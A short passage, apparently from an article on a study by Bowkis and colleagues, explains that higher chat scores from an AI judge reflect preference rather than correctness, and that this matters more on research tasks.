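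A higher chat score also means only that a judge preferred the replies, not that they were correct. When the researchers replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, chat training still came out ahead, but all the scores fell. Preference may be a reasonable measure of quality for everyday requests. But on the research tasks that concern Bowkis and colleagues, people may prefer work that is wrong, so the same rise in scores would not show that the model had become more reliable.
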